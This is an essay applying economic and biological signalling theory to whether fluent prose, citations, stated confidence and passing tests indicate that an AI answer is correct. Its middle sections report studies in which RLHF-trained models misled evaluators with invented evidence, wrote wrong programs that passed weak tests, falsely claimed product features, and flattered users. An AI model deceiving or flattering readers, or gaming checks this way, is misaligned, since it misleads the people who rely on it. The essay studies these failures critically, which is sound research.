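# Which signals of AI output reliability stay honest when fluent prose is free

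## What makes a signal honest

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask such models for medical facts, legal arguments, program code and much else, often because they could not have produced the answer themselves. These readers cannot judge the answer directly, so they rely on features such as how well it reads, whether it names sources and how sure it sounds. Economists and biologists have studied whether signals like these deserve trust since the 1970s. Their work, known as signalling theory, covers situations where one party knows something, another has to act on it, and the first gains from being believed.

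That theory can apply to language models because of how developers train them. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Most developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs and further training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and use its scores for most of the training. Features that please raters therefore tend to become more common, whether or not they accompany correct answers.

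### One answer with five signs

Suppose a nurse asks a model how to reduce a drug's dose for a patient with weak kidneys, and for a small program to calculate it. The reply is clearly written, cites three journal articles, states 95% confidence in the formula, sets out the reasoning line by line, and ends with a program that passes a test. Each of these is a signal, meaning a feature of an output that readers treat as evidence of correctness and that the model or its training can adjust.

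If the formula is wrong, the prose can be just as clear, because writing clearly takes no knowledge of kidneys. The AI can write "95% sure" above a wrong formula as easily as above a right one. The reasoning could read smoothly despite a false step, though a pharmacist might catch it. Inventing an article title takes no more effort than citing a real one, but the nurse can look it up. A passing test is the hardest of the five signals to produce with a wrong formula, because the program has to return the expected number. A wrong formula will usually miss it, unless the test covers only an easy case or the expected number came from the same wrong formula.

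A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of correct outputs that have the signal divided by the share of wrong outputs that have it. If a signal appears on 80 of 100 correct answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones, its ratio is 4. A reader who began at even odds should move to odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A reader who expected only one answer in ten to be right should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%, and still expect the answer to be wrong. If good prose appears on 98 of the correct answers and 96 of the wrong ones, its ratio is 1.02, and it should barely change either reader's estimate. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved in general that one observation is better news than another, whatever the observer believed beforehand, exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher.

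Some signals, such as stated confidence, come in degrees. A common measure for these is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. If we draw one correct and one wrong answer at random from the same 200, only the correct one has the signal 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Both or neither have it 32% of the time, which counts half, so the signal's AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the good prose.

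### Spence's condition

Both measures describe how well a signal performs now. They don't explain what keeps senders with wrong answers from using it, and without an explanation we have little reason to expect the ratio to last.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models how a signal can be honest. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is before hiring, but can see whether the applicant has, say, a degree. In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 and others 2. Education doesn't change what anyone produces, but *y* units of it cost the less productive group *y* and the more productive group only *y*/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants won't enrol if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, so the threshold must be above 1. More productive applicants will enrol if 2 − *y\**/2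 is more than 1, so the threshold must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, and their later work confirms the belief on which the employer based the wages. Economists call this a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, both groups do the same thing and the employer learns nothing.

The same calculation applies to an AI answer. Suppose being believed is worth $10 to the sender, and the signal costs $2 when the answer is correct and $12 when it is wrong. Then suppose a new technology halves both costs.

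| Cost if correct | Cost if wrong | Worth of being believed | Net if correct | Net if wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 | −2 | Separating |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 4 | Pooling |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | −1 | Separating |

A signal separates correct answers from wrong ones only if the gain from being believed is more than a sender with a correct answer must give up to send it, and less than a sender with a wrong answer must give up. Halving both amounts keeps their ratio at six to one, but the signal now fails when the gain is 10 and works when it is 5. Whether a signal is honest therefore depends on how much the sender stands to gain, and a signal that works well for small matters may fail on the questions where belief is worth most.

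*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) uses this reasoning to explain what AI does to human signals such as a carefully written letter. If AI lets people who found the task hard do it as easily as those who found it easy, the signal no longer distinguishes the two groups. If AI instead halves the effort for everyone, the signal can still distinguish them, but only when the sender has less to gain.

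Spence called the difference in costs necessary but not sufficient for signaling. Suppose education comes only in blocks of one unit or three. Three units cost the productive group 1.5, which is more than the gain of 1, and one unit costs too little to set them apart. Nobody signals, even though education costs the productive group less than it costs the other group.

Everyone can also send a signal without anyone learning from it. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the employer assumes that an applicant without a degree is certainly unproductive, while one with a degree is of average productivity, worth 1.5. Everyone then gets the degree as long as it costs less than 0.5, because going without is worse. Spence pointed out that such a prerequisite can persist even though it serves no function, and that it does not depend on any difference in costs. Lists of references on AI answers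 could plausibly end up this way, with raters marking down answers that lack one and no answer gaining from having one.

### The handicap principle and its correction

Biologists faced the same puzzle in animals. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is believable because it is a burden, and only a strong bird could cope with dragging it around. Many people concluded from this handicap principle that a signal is honest because it burdens the signaller, and they still often repeat that rule when discussing signalling.

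The rule is wrong, as the numbers above suggest it could be. If a signal costs every sender 9 and the stake is 10, every sender still uses it, so it doesn't separate honest senders from deceivers. If it costs a deceiver 12 but gains an honest sender 1, it separates the two perfectly, at no cost to the honest sender.

In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) proved for a broad class of models that honest signals need not be costly. They describe the sender's fitness as a benefit modified by a trade-off, and expand the trade-off around the point where signalling is honest. The first of the three leading terms is the honest sender's cost at that point. The second, the slope, makes the best amount for the sender to request equal the best amount for the receiver to give. The third, the curvature, ensures that the sender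 loses by departing from that point. Honesty restricts only the slope and the curvature, so an honest signal may have a high cost, no cost or a net benefit for the sender. (When benefits and trade-offs multiply instead of adding, the terms can't be separated this way, but cost-free and beneficial honest signals still exist.) The potential cost of cheating deters deception. Earlier modellers found that honest signals must be costly because they had assumed that the weakest animals send no signal and incur no cost, and that cost only rises from there.

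*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) provides some experimental support. In its experiment, 196 students in Budapest played a game in which senders, secretly assigned high or low quality, chose between two meaningless symbols, and receivers decided whether to hand over a prize worth 1,200 forints. When switching to the "high" symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints and high-quality senders 200, 71% of the signals were honest. This fell to 56% when the switch cost both kinds 1,500, and to 49%, no better than chance, when the two symbols cost the same. Changing the honest sender's own cost from a gain of 100 forints to a loss of 100 made no significant difference, but that range is narrow compared with a prize of 1,200, so the experiment provides little evidence about very heavy handicaps. Even in the best condition, receivers judged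 correctly only 58% of the time.

Perfect sorting may be too much to hope for, but a signal can still be useful without it. In the earlier example, where separation failed, the signal cost 1 for a correct answer and 6 for a wrong one, and the stake was 10. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and relying on an answer is worthwhile only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. If every answer carried the signal, the reader would rely on none of them. If only correct answers carried it, the reader would rely on every signalled answer, and senders of wrong answers would start using the signal too. The stable outcome is a mixture in which all correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones carry the signal, so a signalled answer is right 80% of the time. The reader relies on 60% of signalled answers, which gives deceivers an expected benefit of 6, equal to their cost. Correct answers are then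 four times as likely as wrong ones to carry the signal, a likelihood ratio of 4.

Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated populations of parents and offspring in which the young signal whether they need food. When both outcomes were possible, the populations evolved partly honest signalling far more often than fully honest, costly signalling. In a hybrid equilibrium, a small cost to deceivers keeps the signal partly informative, but as the cost approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a state in which the receiver ignores the signal.

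### When free words inform

Cheap talk can also be honest. It is a message that takes no effort to send, binds nobody, and cannot be checked directly by the listener, such as "95% sure" standing alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that being easy to send does not make such a message worthless, because the listener's response has consequences and the speaker may care a good deal about them.

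In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and miserable in the demanding one with low ability, she tells the truth, and the employer does well to believe her. If she instead wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

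In most real cases, the sender's and receiver's interests partly match. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such a sender will report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. For example, suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 0.1 too high and dislikes misses in either direction equally. Exact reports can't stay credible, because the receiver would subtract 0.1 and the sender would then add another 0.1. But the sender can credibly say "low" for anything under 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver then guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so anyone below 0.3 prefers "low" and anyone above prefers "high". If the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line works and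 the reports convey nothing. On this account, a rough verdict can be credible where a two-digit percentage is not.

There is also always an equilibrium in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. But Farrell and Rabin think that people who share a language seldom end up in it when they have no reason to deceive each other.

Whether a language model's interests match its users' depends on what training rewards. If the reward depended only on whether users ended up with right results, the model would gain nothing by overclaiming, and a free statement of confidence could be informative. If raters like a confident tone for its own sake, the model is closer to the Sally who wants the demanding job in either case.

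Lying can also carry a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models senders whose penalty grows the further they stray from the truth. Almost all of them still exaggerate. The receiver expects this and discounts their claims, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than he is. Near the top of the scale, senders of different quality make the same highest claims. The heavier the penalty, the closer claims come to the truth. A model whose training penalised overclaiming only mildly would probably behave similarly, marking a great many answers "95% sure", and readers would learn to discount that figure.

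### Evidence that a reader can check

When the penalty for lying is unlimited, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman (1981) analyses this case in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A seller has boxes that hold up to 100 apples, knows how many are in each, and may print any true statement on the label. A buyer who sees no label can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three". A label that says "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven". Since buyers assume the worst about anything left out, the seller does best to disclose everything. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal facts but not misreport them.

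If an AI answer cites no sources on the kind of question where they are easy to find, the reader therefore has grounds to suspect that none support it. Similarly, the reader might ask about the missing tests when a program comes with a single passing one.

The argument depends on conditions that AI answers often fail to meet. The apple buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples, but a reader seldom knows whether a model lacked evidence, had it and left it out, or never looked. The evidence also has to be easy to communicate and check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers. The doctor may have excellent grounds, but the patient might need four years of medical school to understand them. Where quality is too hard to check, Grossman's substitute is a warranty against some visible failure, which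 penalizes the seller if that failure occurs. A reader can check that a cited article exists as easily as a buyer can check a diamond's weight, but checking whether the article supports the formula may be closer to the doctor's case.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo combine signalling with another mechanism, the proof of knowledge from computer science. In such a proof, one party convinces another that it has some knowledge or ability by doing things that would be next to impossible without it. The procedure must be complete, meaning that a sincere prover can always convince the verifier, and valid, meaning that an impostor can do so only with a probability that the verifier can make as small as desired. An impostor with an even chance on each of ten independent questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. Oral examinations work roughly like this, and it helps a great deal that the examiner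 chooses the questions after hearing the candidate.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo worry that AI breaks the link between people's performance and their ability. A detailed apology used to show that its author had understood the harm, but now a short prompt can produce one. They cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people judged apologies less sincere when AI had done much of the writing, but not when it had only helped with spelling. Their argument is about people and does not automatically apply to a model's own answers. A model that answers ten follow-up questions about kidneys has shown some competence with kidneys, but it could still have this formula wrong, and nobody should assume that its abilities are linked in the way a pharmacist's are. Unlike a proof of knowledge, a formal proof that a computer can check certifies the claim itself, whoever or whatever produced it.

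### Signals and cues

A cue is a feature that carries information about whether an answer is correct but, unlike a signal, wasn't produced to influence the reader. If the nurse asked the model the same question in five separate conversations and got five different formulas, the disagreement would be a cue. It isn't visible in any single answer, and training usually hasn't targeted it.

Spence drew a related distinction between signals, which an applicant can alter, and indices, such as age, which the applicant cannot. Which category a trait belongs to can depend on incentives. A loan applicant could buy a house to impress the lender, but the house would cost far more than the loan is worth, so nobody buys one for that reason, and Spence counts house ownership as an index. A cue in an AI system can more easily become a signal. Developers who notice that a feature accompanies correct answers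 may start to reward it, which turns it into a signal that training can manipulate.

### The model as a sender

In the nurse's case, the sender is the model together with the training that shaped it. The hidden type is whether this output is correct, where in Spence's story it was the applicant's productivity, so the same model can change type from one answer to the next. The receiver is the nurse or, during training, the raters and the reward model that stand in for future readers.

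Writing "95% sure" takes the same computing power whether the formula below it is right or wrong, so any difference in penalty has to come from training, mostly as lost reward. Suppose a confident tone earns 10 points of approval, and graders who check an answer take off an average of 12 points for a confident wrong answer and 2 for a confident right one, since graders make mistakes too. Training would then remove the confident tone from wrong answers and keep it on right ones. If the graders check only every second answer, the expected losses fall to 6 and 1, which is the halved case in the table, and training would put "95% sure" on everything.

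Stricter grading can make a signal harder to earn with a wrong answer than with a right one, but only if the graders can tell the two apart. If they cannot, they mark both down alike, however strict they are. This is Spence's condition with graders in place of tuition fees, and it seems to me to need no special assumption about AI. It also gives a reason to expect more from signals that a machine can grade, such as a test it can run, than from signals graded on a hurried person's impression.

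Signaling theory doesn't require intent, so it can apply to a model that intends nothing, though the analogy is imperfect in other ways. Spence noted that a person who gets an education "need not think of himself as signaling", and Számadó, Zachar and colleagues make the same point about a courting male, who need not know his own quality as long as his display varies with his condition. A model's signal must likewise vary with something in its workings that differs between right and wrong outputs. If the model learned a false formula from many sources, just as it learned true ones, there may be no such difference, and then no reward scheme can make its stated confidence distinguish them.

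Spence's applicants also have their ability before they enrol, whereas a model may change its answer while producing the signal. A model that runs a test, sees it fail and repairs the program has improved the output as well as signalled its quality. Spence allowed for education that makes people more productive, and observed that if it does so cheaply enough, everyone will invest in it and it may stop working as a signal. Readers would hardly mind losing the signal this way, provided that the repair fixed the formula and didn't just get the program past the test.

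Feedback is the hardest difference to overcome. Spence's employer learns what the people he hires can do and revises his beliefs until they fit. The nurse may never learn whether the formula was right, and neither may the raters whose approval shaped the model, who are different people from the readers who rely on it. Mistaken beliefs about a signal's reliability can therefore last a long time, and readers may now trust good prose or a list of references more or less than is warranted.

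## How training weakens the signals it rewards

Raters reward the features they trust, so training spreads those features to more answers, including wrong ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People now usually shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. This version doesn't explain why the regularity collapses, how far, or whether anything can prevent it, but for RLHF the steps are specific enough to work out.

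### From a rater's shortcut to every answer

The weakening starts with how raters judge answers. Someone with a couple of minutes to compare two answers about kidney dosing can't check the formula, and will tend to go by what is easy to see, such as a tidy list, technical vocabulary or a confident tone. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of ratings. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context, and reports that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Judging harm differs from judging facts, so this is better evidence that averaging doesn't remove the effects of raters' shortcuts than of which shortcuts they use on a dosing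 question.

The reward model then learns whatever predicts the ratings. If answers with lists won more often, the model scores lists higher, whether raters liked the lists or the better answers happened to contain them. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form of RLHF, in which training balances the reward model's score against a penalty for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, each possible answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1. A fixed reward bonus for a feature therefore multiplies the odds of that feature by the same number on every question.

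Suppose a model cites sources in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Training then adds a bonus for citing sources, which multiplies the odds of a citation by ten in both groups. Among correct answers the odds rise from 1.5 to 15, so 94% now cite sources. Among wrong answers they rise from 0.25 to 2.5, or 71%, and the likelihood ratio drops to 1.3. If the bonus multiplies the odds by a hundred instead, the shares are 99% and 96%, and the ratio is 1.03. The ratio falls even though the bonus is the same for both groups, because the share of correct answers with citations starts higher and cannot exceed 100%.

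As this happens, a missing sign becomes stronger evidence of a wrong answer. Wrong answers were originally twice as likely as correct ones to lack sources, and after the hundredfold change they are nearly six times as likely. But by then so few answers lack sources that readers will seldom be able to use this evidence.

The same arithmetic explains why imperfect ratings improve models at all. If a model answers the same question correctly only some of the time, and its correct and incorrect answers include sources at the same rates as before, then rewarding sources also favours correct answers. If half its answers are correct at the start, the tenfold bonus raises that share to about 70%. It can never pass 75%, because that is the share of answers with sources that were correct at the start.

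### How much weight a gameable signal deserves

An equal bonus everywhere is a simplification, because a sign is easier to inflate on some answers than on others. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this unevenness. Their examples are websites that optimise for search engines and sellers who buy fake reviews, but the model carries over to AI answers quite directly. The reader sees

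x = η + mβγ

where x is how good the answer looks and η is how good it is. The gaming ability γ is how far training can raise the look of this particular answer without improving it. The reader's estimate of quality moves by β for each unit of x, so β is the weight that the reader puts on the signal, and m is how manipulable the signal is in general. A heavier weight gives training more reason to inflate x.

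The inflation does harm because γ varies between answers, so a high x might mean a good answer or just one that was easy to polish. If γ were the same for every answer, the reader could subtract the inflation without losing any information.

If η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and every variable is measured from its average, the variance of x is 1 + m²β², of which quality contributes 1. The best estimate of quality multiplies x by 1/(1 + m²β²), which is also the share of the variance in quality that the signal explains. A weight is self-consistent if it is still the best one after the sender adapts to it, which requires β = 1/(1 + m²β²), or β + m²β³ = 1. The solution is β = 0.5 at m = 2, since 0.5 + 4 × 0.125 = 1, and β = 0.2 at m = 10. The signal therefore explains half of the variance in quality when m is 2 and a fifth when m is 10.

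Readers who don't adjust can do much worse. Before anyone relied on the signal, x equaled η, so the right weight was 1. If readers still use that weight when m = 2, their estimate is off by 2γ and their mean squared error is 4. If they ignored the signal and always guessed the average, it would be 1.

A reader can reduce error by giving the signal less than the self-consistent weight. For a weight β, the mean squared error is (1 − β)² + m²β⁴. At m = 2, the self-consistent weight of 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, while a weight of about 0.42 gives the minimum, 0.34 + 0.12 = 0.46.

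Lowering the weight helps at first because it reduces the error from information missing in the signal by more than it increases the error from misusing the signal. At 0.5 the reader uses the signal perfectly, so all of the error is missing information. Lowering the weight to 0.49 makes inflation slightly less worthwhile, which reduces the missing information by about 0.010. Misuse adds only about 0.0008, because small departures from a best choice add very little error. At 0.42 the missing information is down to 0.41 and the misuse has grown to 0.05, and lowering the weight further increases the total error. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive self-consistent one, even when quality and gaming ability are correlated.

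This only works for a reader whose weight affects the sender, and who sticks to it. Once the sender has adapted to a weight of 0.42, the best reading of the signal is 0.59, so the reader is always tempted to trust it more. The nurse should trust it more, because the nurse's reading habits don't affect the next model. A developer, however, decides how many points a list of references earns during training, and keeping that number down makes references more informative for everyone, though competition may make this difficult. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, and a developer whose answers look plainer than a competitor's could plausibly lose users for the same reason.

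The gains are also modest. At m = 10, the best weight is about 0.16 and cuts the error only from 0.80 to 0.77, so under-use helps little when a signal is very easy to game. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) found that higher stakes or easier manipulation make an action reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural quality. It also found that showing the action to additional observers can make it less informative to existing ones. Advice on which features to look for might therefore do some harm if enough people follow it and developers notice.

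All of this assumes that gaming a signal does nothing to improve the answer. If adding references forced a model to look things up, the answer would improve along with the signal, and the case for giving that signal a low weight would be weaker.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of the mechanism with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program for a difficult problem, and computing students had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the model had been through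 RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward models for the passages. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human ratings for the programs, so they rewarded passing the two easiest tests as a stand-in for a quick human check.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
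|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points for programs. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so the increase did not come from less effort. The trained models' arguments contradicted themselves less often and included more convincing invented evidence, and their wrong programs more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

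The models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the training rewards were proxies for human judgment. A more serious objection concerns how the researchers trained them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code for the passage task. They found that the reward model never received the passage, and that the model in training received so short an extract that 86–88% of questions could not be answered from it. The model in training could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have detected correct answers.

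Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. They then switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage, had it reason before answering, showed the passage to the reward model as well, and trained again with general preferences as the reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. They did not repeat the human evaluations, retrain with the task-specific reward, or rerun the programming experiment.

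Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long inputs is common in practice. Their reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. This seems a fair description of some raters, though the paper should have mentioned the choice. Differences between the graders also help reconcile the two experiments. Training produced persuasion when the grader couldn't tell right from wrong, and better answers when it could. The original result is evidence about what happens when the grader can't tell, but it is a poor guide to how often RLHF creates that situation.

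A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of the missing text by studying a shopping assistant that could see product details hidden from the customer. The experiment varied whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that it did in 87.5% of cases where this was true and 11.8% of cases where it was false, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. After training for the customer's immediate satisfaction, the figures were 97.8% and 67.9%, a ratio of 1.4. Where the product details didn't mention the feature, claims that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. After training, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating.

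This is worse than the equal bonus described earlier would produce. A bonus that raised true claims to 97.8% would have raised false ones to about 46%, and claims about features missing from the product details to about 63%. Training therefore inflated the claim more where it was false than where it was true, and most where the model had no information either way. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions. They concluded that the model had stopped reporting its beliefs more than it had become confused about the products. The information was still in the model, but readers could no longer get much of it from the claim. This was again a small model, trained for immediate satisfaction, so the numbers are better evidence of how large the effect can get than of its usual size.

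### What reward models overvalue

Developers seldom publish their reward models, but researchers have tested several open ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train four of them. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, barely above chance.

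To see how these leanings in the training data affected reward models, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, fuller of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The model then rewrote each one back, so that both versions had traces of machine rewriting. People slightly disliked the added features on average, with a correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices. For a strong reward model the correlation was +0.36. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. On structure they disagreed in only about 15%, because people liked lists too. The human comparison used 100 pairs per feature, so these rates are approximate. Still, it seems that a reward model can turn a slight leaning in its data into a strong preference that the raters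 don't share when the content is held fixed.

Training can also weaken a confident tone as a signal of reliability. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a public leaderboard at the time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training against such a reward model would teach a language model to drop the hedge, even when uncertainty is warranted.

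Reward models also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model otherwise got right, it picked the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

The oldest of the five models scored long answers higher, as earlier research would suggest. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reader who has learned to suspect padding may therefore be correcting for a bias of the previous generation of models. The same could happen with any other sign that developers try to correct.

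### Advisers with a stated bias

Exaggeration does much less damage when it is uniform. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as advisers in Crawford and Sobel's setting. The adviser wants the reader to overestimate a number between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount, called the bias. With a bias of 0.12, the theory allows only two credible messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26".

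The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, which is neither that vague nor strictly honest. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Anyone who has seen enough reports alongside the true numbers can subtract the bias and recover nearly all the information. On a scale where 1 is full information, the messages scored 0.82 at the largest bias, against 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. These averages leave out one model that often broke the message format. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, gaming ability was almost the same for every report, so it muddled the information very little.

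That is reassuring only to a reader who has a record of past reports and outcomes. Most people who ask a model for advice have no such record, and someone who took the number at face value would be wrong by the full bias every time.

Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made a negligible difference. When told how many ranges a credible report could have, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20–99% of messages, while the others almost never did. So some models can use the vague strategy, but none did so unprompted. Vagueness would have lowered their payoff, so this isn't evidence of restraint. With a bias of 0.12 and a reader who had learned to decode the reports, the sender's average loss was 0.014 from an exact report and 0.050 from the two-range report. The incentive also came from a prompt, and no training rewarded the models for acting on it.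 The shopping assistant is better evidence of what that kind of training does.

### Three kinds of training pressure

How training changes a signal depends on what it rewards. Suppose training changes the relevant odds tenfold for the earlier model, which cites sources in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

| What training does | Sign on correct answers | Sign on wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
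|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Rewards the look of the sign | 94% | 71% | 1.3 |
| Rewards the property it stands for | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Penalises the sign when it is false | 60% | 2% | 25 |

Training rewarded the appearance of reliability in both the shopping assistant and the arguments about passages that the reward model couldn't see. This can happen without bad intentions when graders respond to a signal but can't check the quality it is supposed to indicate.

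When training rewards correctness itself, the signal keeps its likelihood ratio and more of the answers are right. For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness on the same two tasks. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than under the proxy rewards. For programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. For passages, the explanations were often unconvincing because the reward did not depend on their quality, and evaluators tended to answer "unsure". Training can therefore make answers more reliable without readers being able to tell.

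Training can reward either the property a signal is meant to indicate or only its appearance, depending on how thorough the check is. A scoring rule can reward accurate stated confidence, and a thorough set of tests can reward working programs. Passing the two easiest tests was meant to show that a program worked, but in practice that check rewarded programs for looking correct.

Penalising false signs can help readers most, because it puts false signs at a disadvantage relative to true ones, as Spence's condition requires. It also depends most on the graders. If they catch only half of the false signs in the example, the average penalty halves, the sign stays on about 7% of wrong answers, and the likelihood ratio is 8 instead of 25. If they can't tell false signs from true ones, the penalty falls on both. Fein and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove the reward models' bias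 towards agreeing with users. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or accepting some other loss.

Retraining helps somewhat. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, vague or otherwise inflated version was marked as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

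A penalty meant to fix one problem can also cause another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model against a current reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65. A likely reason is that hedges add length, so training a model to be brief removes them. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which is some evidence that ordinary RLHF doesn't always damage the signals readers use.

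Developers could easily miss a shift like this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that developers can't tell from any score computed on a fixed set of answers whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overshot, because the trained model writes different answers from those in the set. They can find out by comparing the model's own outputs with and without the correction, as long as they also measure the features the correction wasn't aimed at. The researchers also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone.

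## What polished prose still tells a reader

Until recently, good writing took time and skill, and readers used it to judge cover letters, business pitches and scientific papers. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 let people produce such writing with little time or skill, and researchers have since measured how much less useful writing quality has become for judging these documents.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

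Workers on Freelancer.com bid for small jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18 on nine criteria. Five of the criteria, which counted double, measured how closely the proposal addressed the specific job. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone.

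Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers valued engagement with the job, while the four generic criteria had no detectable value to them. They had good reason to value engagement, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, and each extra point on the scale went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals were informative even though workers spent only a minute and a half on the average application.

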